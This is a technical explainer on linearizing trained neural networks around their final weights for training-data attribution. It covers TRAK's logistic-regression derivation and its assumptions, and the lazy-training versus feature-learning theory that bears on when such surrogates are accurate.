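# Linearized after-kernel surrogates and when they approximate trained networks

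## What does it mean to replace a trained network with a linear model around its final weights?

Training-data attribution traces a machine-learning model's output back to the examples it learned from. Suppose an image classifier labels a cat as a dog. Its developer may want to know which of the 50,000 training photographs are responsible, and whether deleting a few of them would fix the mistake. The direct method is to delete photographs, retrain the model and check its output. Retraining a large neural network even once takes a lot of compute, and doing so for every photograph is infeasible. Researchers therefore look for a simpler model that approximates the network and whose dependence on the training data they can work out with algebra.

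One such stand-in is the network's first-order Taylor expansion around its final weights. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) built a widely used attribution method, TRAK, on this expansion. TRAK is short for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel", and the after kernel is another way of writing the expansion. On their benchmarks, TRAK did about as well as a method that needs thousands of trained networks, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

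The expansion is a linear model, and statisticians understand linear models very well, far better than anyone understands trained networks. How far conclusions about the linear model carry over to the network depends on which of several purposes people use it for.

### The expansion

A neural network computes an output f(x;θ) from an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and a vector θ of weights. Suppose the output is a single number, such as a classifier's score for "cat". Training adjusts θ to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit the training labels, and stops at the final weights θ*. People normally use the trained network by varying x with the weights fixed at θ*, but linearizing it means fixing x and working out how the output would change if the weights moved away from θ*.

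For very small moves the gradient ∇f(x;θ*) settles the matter. It holds one derivative per parameter, the rate at which the output on x changes as that parameter increases. These derivatives are the gradient features of x, and a network with ten million parameters has ten million of them for every input. The expansion is

f̂(x;θ) = f(x;θ*) + ∇f(x;θ*)·(θ − θ*)

where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up". The first term is the trained network's output on x. The second is a correction proportional to how far the weights have moved. The function f̂ is the linearized surrogate.

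The surrogate is linear in θ, but it is usually as nonlinear in x as the network itself, because computing f(x;θ*) and ∇f(x;θ*) both require running x through every layer. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about an expansion at the start of training, noting that very wide networks are linear in their parameter updates "but not usually their inputs". A linearized image classifier is therefore very different from a linear classifier on pixels, since it applies a linear model to gradient features that the network computes nonlinearly from the pixels.

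### A network with two weights

Consider the network f(x) = a·relu(bx), where relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If training ends at a = 2 and b = 1, the input x = 3 gives an output of 2 × 3 = 6. At these weights, the derivative with respect to a is relu(bx) = 3, and the derivative with respect to b is ax = 6, so the gradient features of this input are (3, 6).

If a increases by 0.1 and b decreases by 0.1, the expansion gives 6 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 5.70, close to the real network's 2.1 × 2.7 = 5.67. If the changes are ten times as large, the expansion gives 6 + 3 − 6 = 3, but the real network gives 3 × relu(0) = 0.

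Because the network multiplies a by b, the expansion's error is the term it leaves out, which is the product of the two changes times x. This term is −0.03 for the nudge and −3 for the push, a hundred times larger because both changes are ten times larger. A real network has such a term for every pair of parameters, plus higher-order terms, so its error has no formula this simple. For small moves in a fixed direction, though, the error still grows roughly with the square of the distance.

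The surrogate equals x(a + 2b − 2) for positive x and 0 for negative x. When b is positive, the network has the same hinge shape, but its slope is ab instead of a + 2b − 2. The two differ more when b is negative. With a = 2 and b = −1, the network outputs 6 at x = −3, while the surrogate outputs 0 there for every choice of a and b because the gradient features of a negative input are (0, 0). Refitting the surrogate, which means solving its own training problem on some dataset with the features held fixed, can therefore change only the slope.

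### The same model as a kernel machine

A kernel scores how similar two inputs are by taking the inner product of their features. In the example, the features of x = 3 are (3, 6) and those of x = 1 are (1, 2), so the kernel value between them is 3×1 + 6×2 = 15. A small step that raises the output at x = 1 most steeply moves the weights along (1, 2), which raises the output at x = 3 by 15 times the step size. The kernel value therefore measures how strongly training on one input changes the output at another.

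Any linear model on gradient features can be rewritten in terms of these values alone. Refit the surrogate by gradient descent, starting at θ*. The loss on training example i depends on the weights only through the output on xᵢ, so its gradient is some number times ∇f(xᵢ;θ*). Every step therefore moves the weights by a weighted sum of the training examples' gradient features, and after any number of steps the total displacement is still such a sum, with one coefficient cᵢ per example. Put that displacement into the expansion and the weights drop out:

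f̂(x) = f(x;θ*) + Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x;θ*)·∇f(x′;θ*)

This is a kernel machine, in which a prediction on x is a baseline plus a sum over training examples, each weighted in proportion to its similarity to x. People who work on attribution like this form, presumably because each training example has its own term in the sum. It also saves space. With 10 million parameters and 50,000 training images, the table of kernel values is 200 times smaller than the table of features. Texts such as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) and *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) call the general principle the "kernel trick". An algorithm that uses features only through their inner products can run on the kernel without handling the features. For squared loss, Lee and colleagues expressed a linearized network's outputs at every moment of training using only the kernel,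 the labels and the starting outputs.

The kernel depends on the weights at which one takes the gradients. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the gradient kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* as a tool for studying training. They observed that if a model is linear in its parameters, gradient descent follows one fixed kernel throughout training. A network's derivatives depend on its current weights, so its kernel is random at initialization and changes during training. They proved that in the limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel is deterministic at initialization and stays constant during training.

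In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes during training. The initial tangent kernel uses gradients at the random starting weights, and the after kernel uses gradients at the final weights. Long (2021) named the after kernel in *Properties of the After Kernel* and credited Fort and colleagues with studying it earlier. In the two-weight network, the kernel value for positive inputs x and x′ is (a² + b²)·x·x′. If training started at a = 1.75 and b = 0.25, the initial tangent kernel between inputs 3 and 1 was about 9.4, and the after kernel is 15. Training is called lazy when it barely changes the kernel, and feature learning when it changes the kernel substantially in response to the data. TRAK uses the after kernel, which already reflects any features the network has learned.

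### What attribution methods try to predict

The simplest quantity to aim for is leave-one-out influence, which is the change in a network's output on a chosen example when the network is retrained without training example i. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the output after removal minus the output from training on all the data. Park and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so that a positive score marks an example that pushed the output up. Comparing numbers across papers therefore requires checking the order of subtraction first. Computing the influence of every training example exactly takes one extra training run per example.

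Randomness in training complicates the choice of what to predict, because two runs on identical data end in different networks if their starting weights or data order differ. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) split a predictor's expected squared error into two parts: its distance from the average retrained output, which a better method could reduce, and the scatter between runs, which no function of the data can predict. One can average out the scatter by training several networks on each dataset, or fix every random choice and predict what this particular network would have become if trained on different data, which Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution. A method could do better on one of these tasks than on the other.

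The usual benchmark, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), tests many removals at once. Researchers retrain the network on random subsets of the training set and record its output on a chosen example. They predict that output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the training examples in it. If three examples have scores 3, 1 and −2, a subset with the first and last of them gets a prediction of 1. They then compute the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the retrained outputs, which is 1 when the two orderings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The LDS is the average of this correlation over many chosen examples. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the training set, with five networks per subset and 2,000 chosen examples.

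The LDS depends only on the ordering of the predicted effects, so overstating every effect tenfold doesn't change the score. The score also depends on how much training data is removed. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, removed 1% or 5% of the training set at random and retrained with all other randomness fixed. On a 10-million-parameter image classifier, the same set of influence scores had an LDS of 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. On a small language model fine-tuned on short stories, the LDS was above 0.99 in both cases. An LDS is therefore hard to interpret without the removal fraction and the training setup.

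Those scores also come from a Taylor expansion, but a different one. Chen and colleagues, like Ilyas and Engstrom before them, give each training example a weight of 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it, then differentiate the final output with respect to these data weights through the entire training run. The linearized surrogate is an expansion in the network's parameters and contains no information about the run. With 1% of the data removed from an image classifier's training set, Ilyas and Engstrom reported an LDS of 0.96 for their expansion, against 0.25 for earlier methods. The surrogate's failure to predict retraining in some cases therefore doesn't show that the effect of data is too nonlinear for any first-order prediction.

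### Three jobs for the surrogate

The easiest use of the linear model is to reproduce the trained network. When θ = θ*, the correction term is zero, so f̂(x;θ*) = f(x;θ*) for every input. This holds for any differentiable network, however it was trained. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) note in a footnote to *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that such a match in accuracy is trivial. In a harder test, they dropped the baseline f(x;θ*) and fitted the after kernel alone to the training labels from scratch. On their image tasks, the resulting model was about as accurate as the network. Unlike the identity at θ*, this result is a finding about the learned features.

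A second use of the linear model is to predict what happens when the weights move slightly from θ*. The prediction is accurate if the move is small enough, but calculus doesn't determine how small that is for a given network. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) offers encouraging evidence from influence functions, an older attribution technique that also relies on derivatives at the final weights. For neural networks, the influence estimates matched leave-one-out retraining poorly, but they matched well when the trained network was instead adjusted to fit one example less closely, with a penalty for drifting from its existing weights and predictions. For most of the networks studied, the error from linearizing and from solving the equations approximately was at least ten times smaller than the other discrepancies. A survey, *Training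 Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), accordingly likens influence functions more to fine-tuning near the final parameters than to retraining from scratch.

Attribution requires a surrogate to do the hardest task, which is to predict the outputs of a network retrained from its starting weights on different data. Reproducing the original network perfectly is no evidence that a surrogate can do this. For example, a lookup table that stores f(x;θ*) for every x and ignores the training set reproduces the network exactly, but it predicts that deleting training examples never changes the network's outputs.

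The surrogate is better than a lookup table because it responds to changes in the training data, but it can respond wrongly. For example, suppose the two-weight network has two training examples, both at x = 1, with labels 5 and −1. The output that minimizes squared loss is their mean, 2, and gradient descent in tiny steps from a = 1.75, b = 0.25 ends at a = 2, b = 1. The surrogate around that point agrees with the network on every input. If the example with label 5 is deleted, the refitted surrogate outputs −1 at x = 1 and hence −3 at x = 3. The retrained network doesn't reach −1 at x = 1, because b shrinks to zero as the output falls, which switches off the relu and makes the gradient vanish. Training stalls with an output of 0 on every positive input. The true influence of the deletion on the output at x = 3 is therefore −6, while the surrogate predicts −9.

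That example is contrived, and deleting half the data is an extreme change, but the mechanism is general. A retrained network learns its features again from scratch, while a refitted surrogate keeps the features learned from the old data. Vyas and colleagues saw a version of this at realistic scale. They took the after kernel of a network trained on 64,000 images and refitted it on training sets of different sizes. The kernel's test error fell more slowly with added data than the test error of networks trained from scratch at each size.

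The surrogate can mispredict the effect of removing even a single training example. Tong and colleagues analysed networks with fewer parameters than training examples, under smoothness conditions that make refitting the surrogate on the full data return exactly the network's own weights. They proved that, even then, the error in the surrogate's leave-one-out influence can be of the same order of magnitude as the influence itself. The surrogate did keep a wide gap between a training example's influence on itself and its influence on unrelated test points, so it may still find the examples that matter most while getting the size of their effects wrong.

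## How does TRAK turn the linearized network into a logistic regression, and what must it assume?

TRAK computes leave-one-out influence for a logistic regression and applies the result to the network. Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, converts a weighted sum of input features into a probability. Since 1981, statisticians have had a formula that approximates how its predictions change when one training example is removed. Turning a neural network into such a model takes only the Taylor expansion and some regrouping of terms.

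### Regrouping the expansion

In binary classification, the network sorts inputs into two classes. Each training example zᵢ consists of an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1. The network's output f(zᵢ;θ) is a logit, a number whose sign gives the predicted class and whose size gives the confidence. The network assigns the correct class a probability of pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−yᵢ·f(zᵢ;θ))), and the logistic loss on the example is −log pᵢ, which equals log(1 + exp(−yᵢ·f(zᵢ;θ))). Training minimizes the sum of these losses.

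Park and colleagues put the expansion f̂ in place of f. Multiplying out the correction term and collecting everything that doesn't depend on θ leaves one constant per example:

f̂(zᵢ;θ) = gᵢ·θ + bᵢ, with gᵢ = ∇f(zᵢ;θ*) and bᵢ = f(zᵢ;θ*) − gᵢ·θ*

The training problem is now to choose θ to minimize

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ·(gᵢ·θ + bᵢ)))

This is a logistic regression with the gradient features gᵢ as inputs, the original labels, and a fixed offset bᵢ for each example. In the two-weight network from the previous section, the input x = 3 has gradient features (3, 6) and output 6 at the final weights (2, 1), so its offset is 6 − (3×2 + 6×1) = −6.

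The offset is zero when the last layer is linear and normalization layers make the output insensitive to the scale of all earlier weights. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, which uses the same linearization to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are.

For a classifier with more than two classes, Park and colleagues define the output as the log-odds of the correct class, f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. The usual multi-class loss, −log p, then equals log(1 + exp(−f)), which is the same logistic regression loss with every label set to +1. This avoids treating every pair of classes as its own binary problem, which would mean about a million problems for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image dataset.

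The method extends to any loss that is convex in the output, meaning that the loss curve never bends downward. The choice of output matters because TRAK linearizes the output as a function of the weights but keeps the loss as a nonlinear function of the output. Park and colleagues advise against using the loss as the output, since it is a strongly curved function of the logit and a straight line fits it badly.

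### Removing one example with a single Newton step

Suppose θ* minimizes the logistic regression's loss. The gradient of the loss is then zero at θ*, and example i contributes −yᵢ(1 − pᵢ)gᵢ to it. Removing example i leaves a gradient of yᵢ(1 − pᵢ)gᵢ, so θ* no longer minimizes the loss. The new minimum has no exact formula, but one step of Newton's method approximates it by fitting a quadratic to the remaining loss at θ* and moving to the quadratic's minimum.

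The shape of the bowl comes from the second derivatives of the loss, known as its Hessian. For the full dataset the Hessian is

H = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) gⱼgⱼᵀ

where gⱼgⱼᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in gⱼ. Removing example i takes one term out of this sum, and a standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives the inverse of what remains. The predicted influence of example i on the output for z, as the original output minus the output after removal, is

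τ(z)ᵢ = yᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · g(z)ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ / (1 − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ)

The factor 1 − pᵢ is large for examples that the model fits badly and close to zero for examples that it classifies correctly with confidence. The middle factor measures the similarity between z and example i. It resembles the after kernel, except that H⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that many other training examples constrain. The denominator corrects for example i's own contribution to the curvature. Park and colleagues print the formula without the label yᵢ, which makes no difference in the multi-class version because every label there is +1. In a binary problem, omitting the label would flip the sign for every example labelled −1. Tong and colleagues' version keeps the sign through the derivative of the loss.

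We can check the single step's accuracy on a logistic regression with one weight and four training examples, all with feature 1 and offset 0. Three examples are labelled +1 and one is labelled −1. The best fit gives +1 a probability of 3/4, so the output is log 3, or about 1.10. Without one of the positive examples, the probability falls to 2/3 and the output to log 2, or about 0.69. The removed example's true influence is therefore about 0.41, and the formula gives 0.44.

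The formula does much worse on the negative example. Removing that example leaves only +1 labels, so a larger weight always improves the fit and the output grows without limit, whereas the formula gives only −1.33.

For a real network, H would be enormous because gᵢ has one entry per parameter, so TRAK multiplies every gᵢ by a random matrix that shrinks it to perhaps a few thousand entries while roughly preserving inner products. Park and colleagues also drop the denominator and the factors pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) inside H, because they found that neither has much effect on the estimates. In the four-example case, these omissions shrink both scores about sevenfold, to 0.06 and −0.19, and leave their ratio unchanged. In general, the distortion varies between examples. The final scores combine several networks trained on random subsets of the data, with small values set to zero.

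TRAK does not fit the logistic regression. It assumes that θ* is the solution and applies the leave-one-out formula there. It also takes the probabilities pᵢ from the network, because computing them from the surrogate would require the offsets bᵢ. The network and the surrogate give identical probabilities at θ*, so this introduces no error if θ* is the surrogate's solution.

### Why the surrogate agrees with the network at θ*

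By the chain rule, the gradient of the network's training loss at θ* is Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ∇f(zᵢ;θ*), where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output. The surrogate's loss has the same gradient at θ*, whether or not training has converged. Its outputs there match the network's, so each ℓ′ᵢ is the same, and its features are the gradients ∇f(zᵢ;θ*). Antorán and colleagues proved this with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, included in the loss, as long as both problems use the same penalty.

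Suppose θ* is a stationary point of the network's loss, so that the gradients of both the network's loss and the surrogate's loss are zero there. Because the surrogate's loss is convex, θ* is a global minimum of it, even if the network's own loss is much lower elsewhere. Refitting the surrogate on the full dataset from θ* therefore leaves the parameters unchanged.

A refit that leaves θ* in place is no better evidence of fidelity than the match in outputs at θ*, because it would happen for any differentiable network. For example, if the two-weight network has a = 2 and b = −1 and all the training inputs are positive, the relu is off for every input. The network then outputs 0 whatever the labels are, and all its gradients are zero, so this is a stationary point. The surrogate also outputs 0 on those inputs for every choice of weights, so θ* trivially minimizes its loss. The two models agree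 perfectly, although the network has learned nothing from its data.

### The curvature that the surrogate leaves out

The loss surfaces of the network and the surrogate have the same height and slope at θ*, but usually different curvature. Differentiating the network's loss twice gives

Σᵢ ℓ″ᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇²f(zᵢ;θ*)

where ℓ″ᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output and ∇²f is the table of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A linear model has no second derivatives in its weights, so the surrogate keeps only the first sum, known as the Gauss–Newton Hessian. Park and colleagues point out that one can also reach TRAK's formula for a single network from influence functions, by replacing the full Hessian with this one.

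Dropping the second sum helps in practice because the first sum never curves downward when the loss is convex in the output. A network's full Hessian often does in some directions, and a Newton step can then move toward a higher loss. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which brought influence functions to deep learning, ran into this problem when its image network had not converged after 500,000 training iterations and the full Hessian was not positive definite. The paper used damping, which adds a small constant (0.01 in that experiment) to the curvature in every direction.

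How much the omission matters depends on the loss. With squared loss, written as ½(f − y)², ℓ′ᵢ is the residual f − y and ℓ″ᵢ is always 1. As the network fits its data more closely, the residuals approach zero, so the dropped sum does too, but the kept sum does not. For a regression network that fits its training set almost perfectly, the surrogate's curvature at θ* is therefore nearly exact.

With logistic loss, the dropped sum's coefficient is ℓ′ᵢ = −yᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the kept sum's is ℓ″ᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Both go to zero as pᵢ approaches 1, but the ratio of their sizes, |ℓ′ᵢ|/ℓ″ᵢ = 1/pᵢ, approaches 1. Fitting the data better therefore shrinks both sums, and the dropped one need not become small relative to the kept one. For an example that the network gets badly wrong, with pᵢ = 0.1, the dropped sum's coefficient is ten times as large as the kept sum's.

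Suppose the two-weight network is trained on a single example with x = 1 and label +1, keeping a = b. In the direction where both weights grow together, the dropped curvature is about 11% of the kept curvature when the network is 99% confident and still about 5% at 99.99%. Under squared loss, a hundredfold smaller residual would cut this ratio about a hundredfold. In the direction where one weight grows and the other shrinks, the kept curvature is zero, so all the curvature comes from the dropped term.

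Deleting data can also stop the dropped Hessian terms from cancelling. In the previous section, the same network was trained with squared loss on two examples at x = 1, labelled 5 and −1. Their residuals at θ* are −3 and 3, so the dropped terms cancel and the network's Hessian matches the surrogate's. Deleting the example labelled 5 leaves only the dropped term from the other example, whose residual is 3. The network's loss on the remaining example therefore curves downward in some directions at θ*, while the surrogate's does not.

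None of this measures how much the omission damages the scores of a large network. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) studied a related question for influence functions and found that, in a controlled classification setting, more accurate Hessian approximations consistently gave better influence scores. They might have made no difference, since the theory behind influence functions holds only in a restricted regime. The result is some reason to worry about the missing curvature, though it doesn't measure the effect on TRAK.

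### What has to be true

TRAK's derivation needs θ* to be a stationary point of the training loss, but in practice it rarely is. Antorán and colleagues say that people "almost never" train networks to convergence, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) gives expense and avoiding overfitting as the usual reasons. *Steering by Influence* (2026) also describes the final weights of modern networks as typically neither optimal nor stationary.

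Weight decay causes a further mismatch, because TRAK's logistic regression contains no penalty. Training with weight decay can stop only where the gradients of the penalty and the data loss cancel, so the data loss's gradient isn't zero there. Antorán and colleagues proved that if the network has normalization layers, its penalized loss has no local minimum at all, because shrinking the weights that feed into those layers lowers the penalty without changing the output.

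When θ* isn't stationary, refitting the surrogate on the full dataset moves the weights away from θ*. Antorán and colleagues recommend this refitting for uncertainty estimates, keeping the gradient features from θ* but solving for the linear model's own optimum. In their tests, training the network for longer was no substitute, because the uncertainty estimates based on θ* and those based on the surrogate's optimum then differed even more.

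TRAK's formula instead ignores the leftover gradient and keeps only the part due to the deleted example. There is a good reason to do this. Retraining an unfinished network without one example changes it partly because training continues, and Bae and colleagues regard that part as a nuisance. Their influence estimates matched a different target well, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It replaces the training labels with the network's own predictions, so the final weights are optimal by construction and only the deletion changes them. Measured against this target, the formula can be accurate at weights that aren't stationary, but it no longer predicts the result of full retraining.

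TRAK must also assume that retraining leaves the weights close enough to θ* for the gradient features to stay roughly the same. This is more plausible when retraining leaves out one example of 50,000 than when it uses a random half of the training set, as Park and colleagues do to test their scores. Bae and colleagues saw the linearization error of influence functions rise sharply as they removed more data. Even a small change to the loss can lead training to different weights, because each step starts from where the last one ended and early differences can grow. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) derives an upper bound on how far the parameters can diverge in this way. It concludes that the divergence is a real problem for influence functions and that we should expect less of them.

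The surrogate's loss must also have a unique minimizer, which is impossible with more parameters than examples. Each example adds curvature in only one direction, so with 50,000 examples and ten million parameters, the loss is flat in at least 9.95 million directions. Moving along those directions doesn't change any training output, but it can change the output on a new input, so the data don't determine the surrogate's prediction. H also has no inverse. Shrinking the gradient features to fewer entries than there are examples usually makes the inverse exist, and so does adding a ridge penalty, which is how Tong and colleagues extend their formulas to this case. Both fixes remove the ambiguity by adding a restriction or penalty that doesn't come from the data.

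Separable data cause a different failure, which should be common. If a classifier's last layer is linear and the network labels every training example correctly, scaling up that layer's weights makes every prediction more confident, so the logistic loss can always fall further. The surrogate also has these weights among its parameters, so its loss can fall in the same way and has no minimum either. Without weight decay, such a network therefore cannot be at a stationary point.

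A tiny training gradient doesn't imply a tiny Newton step, because the curvature is tiny as well. With a single example, the step raises the logit by 1/p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so the step is still about 1 when the network is very confident.

Finally, the surrogate has to be accurate without any information about the training run. The training run matters even for linear models when many solutions fit equally well. Bae and colleagues note that, with a quadratic loss, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. Refitting from θ* and retraining from the original random weights can therefore reach different solutions, although both minimize the same loss. Averaging over several networks, as TRAK does, reduces the noise from any one run, but each network's surrogate still leaves out the path training took.

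### What Park and colleagues offer in support

Park and colleagues don't prove that real networks meet these conditions. They write that earlier work suggests the linearization "can be relatively accurate, especially for overparameterized neural networks", and cite four papers. One, by Jacot and colleagues, proves that the features stay fixed in infinitely wide networks. Another is Long's study of the after kernel. But having more parameters than examples, as overparameterized networks do, also leaves the surrogate without a unique minimizer.

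"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" lists as a limitation that TRAK's effectiveness depends on "the suitability of the linear approximation". It predicts that the approximation will keep working for larger models, based on its own experiments and on work by Malladi and colleagues that applied the tangent kernel to language tasks. It also defends the single Newton step empirically, arguing that TRAK's effectiveness across many settings suggests the step is accurate in practice. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because TRAK can get a good LDS without getting the size of the effects right.

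## When does a network stay close to its linearization during training?

TRAK's best case is lazy training, where every retraining run would use roughly the same gradient features as the original run, and a linear model on those features could predict the result. Theorists know fairly precisely what makes training lazy, but they usually linearize around the random starting weights, θ₀, so applying their results to TRAK takes an extra step.

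### How outputs can change while features stay fixed

Any network follows its linearization for a while, because the first few steps hardly move the weights. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training "lazy" only if the network and its linearization stay close until training stops. Their condition for this is that a small gradient step lowers the loss by a much larger percentage than it changes the gradient features. The loss can then fall to almost nothing before the features change noticeably.

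For squared loss, the condition is

κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖∇²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖∇f(θ₀)‖² ≪ 1

f(θ₀) lists the network's initial outputs on the training examples and y lists the labels, so the first factor is the distance training has to cover. The second factor, the curvature, measures how quickly the gradient features change as the weights move. The denominator is the squared size of the gradient.

κ is a rough estimate of how much the features change over the whole run. To reach the labels, the weights have to move about ‖f(θ₀) − y‖/‖∇f(θ₀)‖. Multiplying by the curvature gives the change in the features along the way, and dividing by ‖∇f(θ₀)‖ again turns it into a fraction of their original size.

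The estimate can be too low because it uses the direction in which the outputs respond fastest, while some labels require movement in slower directions, which takes longer. Chizat and colleagues' general bound for squared loss accordingly grows with the square of the training time. They also proved a bound that holds however long training lasts, if the model can fit any labels near its starting outputs and its output scale is large enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training can be lazy even when κ is large.

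### Output scale

The simplest way to make a network lazy is to multiply its output by a large constant s. If the output starts at zero, its initial distance to the labels stays the same, while the gradient and the curvature both grow by a factor of s. The gradient is squared in the denominator of κ, so κ falls by a factor of s, and a tiny movement of the weights is enough to fit the data. This works for almost any differentiable model with any number of parameters, so Chizat and colleagues attribute laziness more to scale than to having many parameters.

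If the network's initial output isn't zero, multiplying it by s also moves it further from the labels, and κ stops falling. Chizat and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the initial output from the network's output throughout training. Larger initial weights have much the same effect as a larger s. In a ReLU network with q layers and no bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^q.

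Lazy training can reduce test accuracy. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two common image classifiers, VGG-11 and a ResNet, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each network both normally and with its output multiplied by ten million to make training lazy. Test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for the ResNet. Part of the drop came from poor optimization, since the lazy networks reached only 61% and 55% accuracy on their training images. But a network that was already lazy at its normal scale would have lost little accuracy from the change, so these two probably weren't lazy when trained normally.

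### Width and parameterization

Width can change the scale implicitly. If a network with one hidden layer of m units outputs the sum of the units' contributions divided by √m, each unit's gradient has a size of about 1/√m, so the squared gradient of the whole network is about m × 1/m = 1 at any width. The curvature is only about 1/√m, because the weights of different units don't interact, so κ shrinks like 1/√m. If the sum is divided by m instead, the squared gradient and the curvature both shrink like 1/m, and κ doesn't shrink with width.

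The infinite-width theorem of Jacot and colleagues uses the 1/√m scaling in every layer. They note that each hidden unit's activation changes less during training as the width grows, but the units' combined change remains large enough to matter. Lower layers therefore still contribute to learning, although no single unit learns a noticeably new feature.

Lee and colleagues proved a version for finite widths. With squared loss and a learning rate below a critical value, the gap between a network of width n and its linearization stays below a multiple of 1/√n throughout training, with high probability. The change in the kernel has the same bound. When they trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps, the kernel's relative change shrank faster with width, roughly as 1/n.

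Lee and colleagues also linearized a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained it on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and found close agreement with the real network. They concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks may be in this regime. That is hard to reconcile with Chizat and colleagues' results for image classifiers, but Lee and colleagues chose wide networks and small learning rates, which both favour lazy training. They also found that the linearization error grows with the size of the dataset, so a width that is enough for 128 examples may not be enough for 50,000.

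*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) places the boundary between feature training and lazy training, in which the network stays close to its linearization, at an output scale proportional to 1/√width. A wide enough network therefore trains lazily at a fixed output scale. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) maps a similar transition for networks with two hidden layers as their width and the scale of their initial weights vary.

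Some architectures don't become lazy however wide they are. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) traces the constant kernel to curvature that shrinks like 1/√m as the width m grows. It also gives cases where the curvature doesn't shrink, such as a network with a single-unit layer between two very wide hidden layers, or a network with a nonlinear function applied to its output. The last case is another reason for TRAK to linearize the logit rather than the nonlinear loss. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reports that for a simplified form of attention, the distance from the kernel limit grows with width.

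Whether a network stays close to its linearization also depends on its parameterization, meaning how the starting weights and learning rate vary with width. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, within a broad family of parameterizations, any infinitely wide network that trains stably and changes at all during training either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result to adaptive optimizers, which rescale each weight's updates. With these optimizers, the alternative to feature learning is a nonlinear version of the kernel regime, so a network that learns no features may still not train like an ordinary kernel machine.

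### Learning rate and loss

The theorems on lazy training assume small steps. For squared loss, gradient descent on a linear model diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the largest curvature of the loss at the start of training. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) shows that a real network can still train at somewhat larger rates. Its loss first rises, which moves the weights into a flatter region, and then falls. A network that trains successfully at such a rate can't be following its linearization, which would diverge.

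In standard practice, each layer's initial weights have variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, and all weights share one learning rate. Infinite-width theory predicts that such networks become lazy if the learning rate shrinks like 1/n as the width n grows, and unstable if it shrinks more slowly. Yet the best learning rates in practice shrink more slowly, often like 1/√n, and training is stable.

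Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, traced this to the loss function. With squared loss, learning rates that shrink more slowly than 1/n, where n is the width, make training diverge. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the logits grow without limit as width increases, but the loss, gradients and hidden activations stay stable. At rates proportional to 1/√n, hidden layers keep learning features at any width. So making a classifier wider doesn't necessarily make it lazier if its developer retunes the learning rate at each size. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) likewise suggests that practical networks learn features because they have finite width and take larger steps than the theory allows.

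Training with cross-entropy for long enough also moves a network away from its linearization, even at small learning rates, because larger logits keep lowering the loss. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that at any finite width, the kernel eventually moves away from its infinite-width limit by at least a fixed amount. That amount can be very small, because the bound is divided by the square of the number of training examples. The proof also assumes unlimited training time, and a wide enough network can stay lazy for any fixed time. But when they trained a network for 100,000 passes to tell odd from even handwritten digits, the kernel values diverged.

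Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found two ways to restore lazy training with cross-entropy. One is to penalize distance from the starting weights θ₀. The other is to give every class a positive target probability, as label smoothing does, so that the best logits are finite. With either method, the gap between a network of large width n and its linearization is roughly proportional to 1/√n throughout training. The theorem doesn't cover networks trained with ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero rather than θ₀.

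### What laziness would do for TRAK

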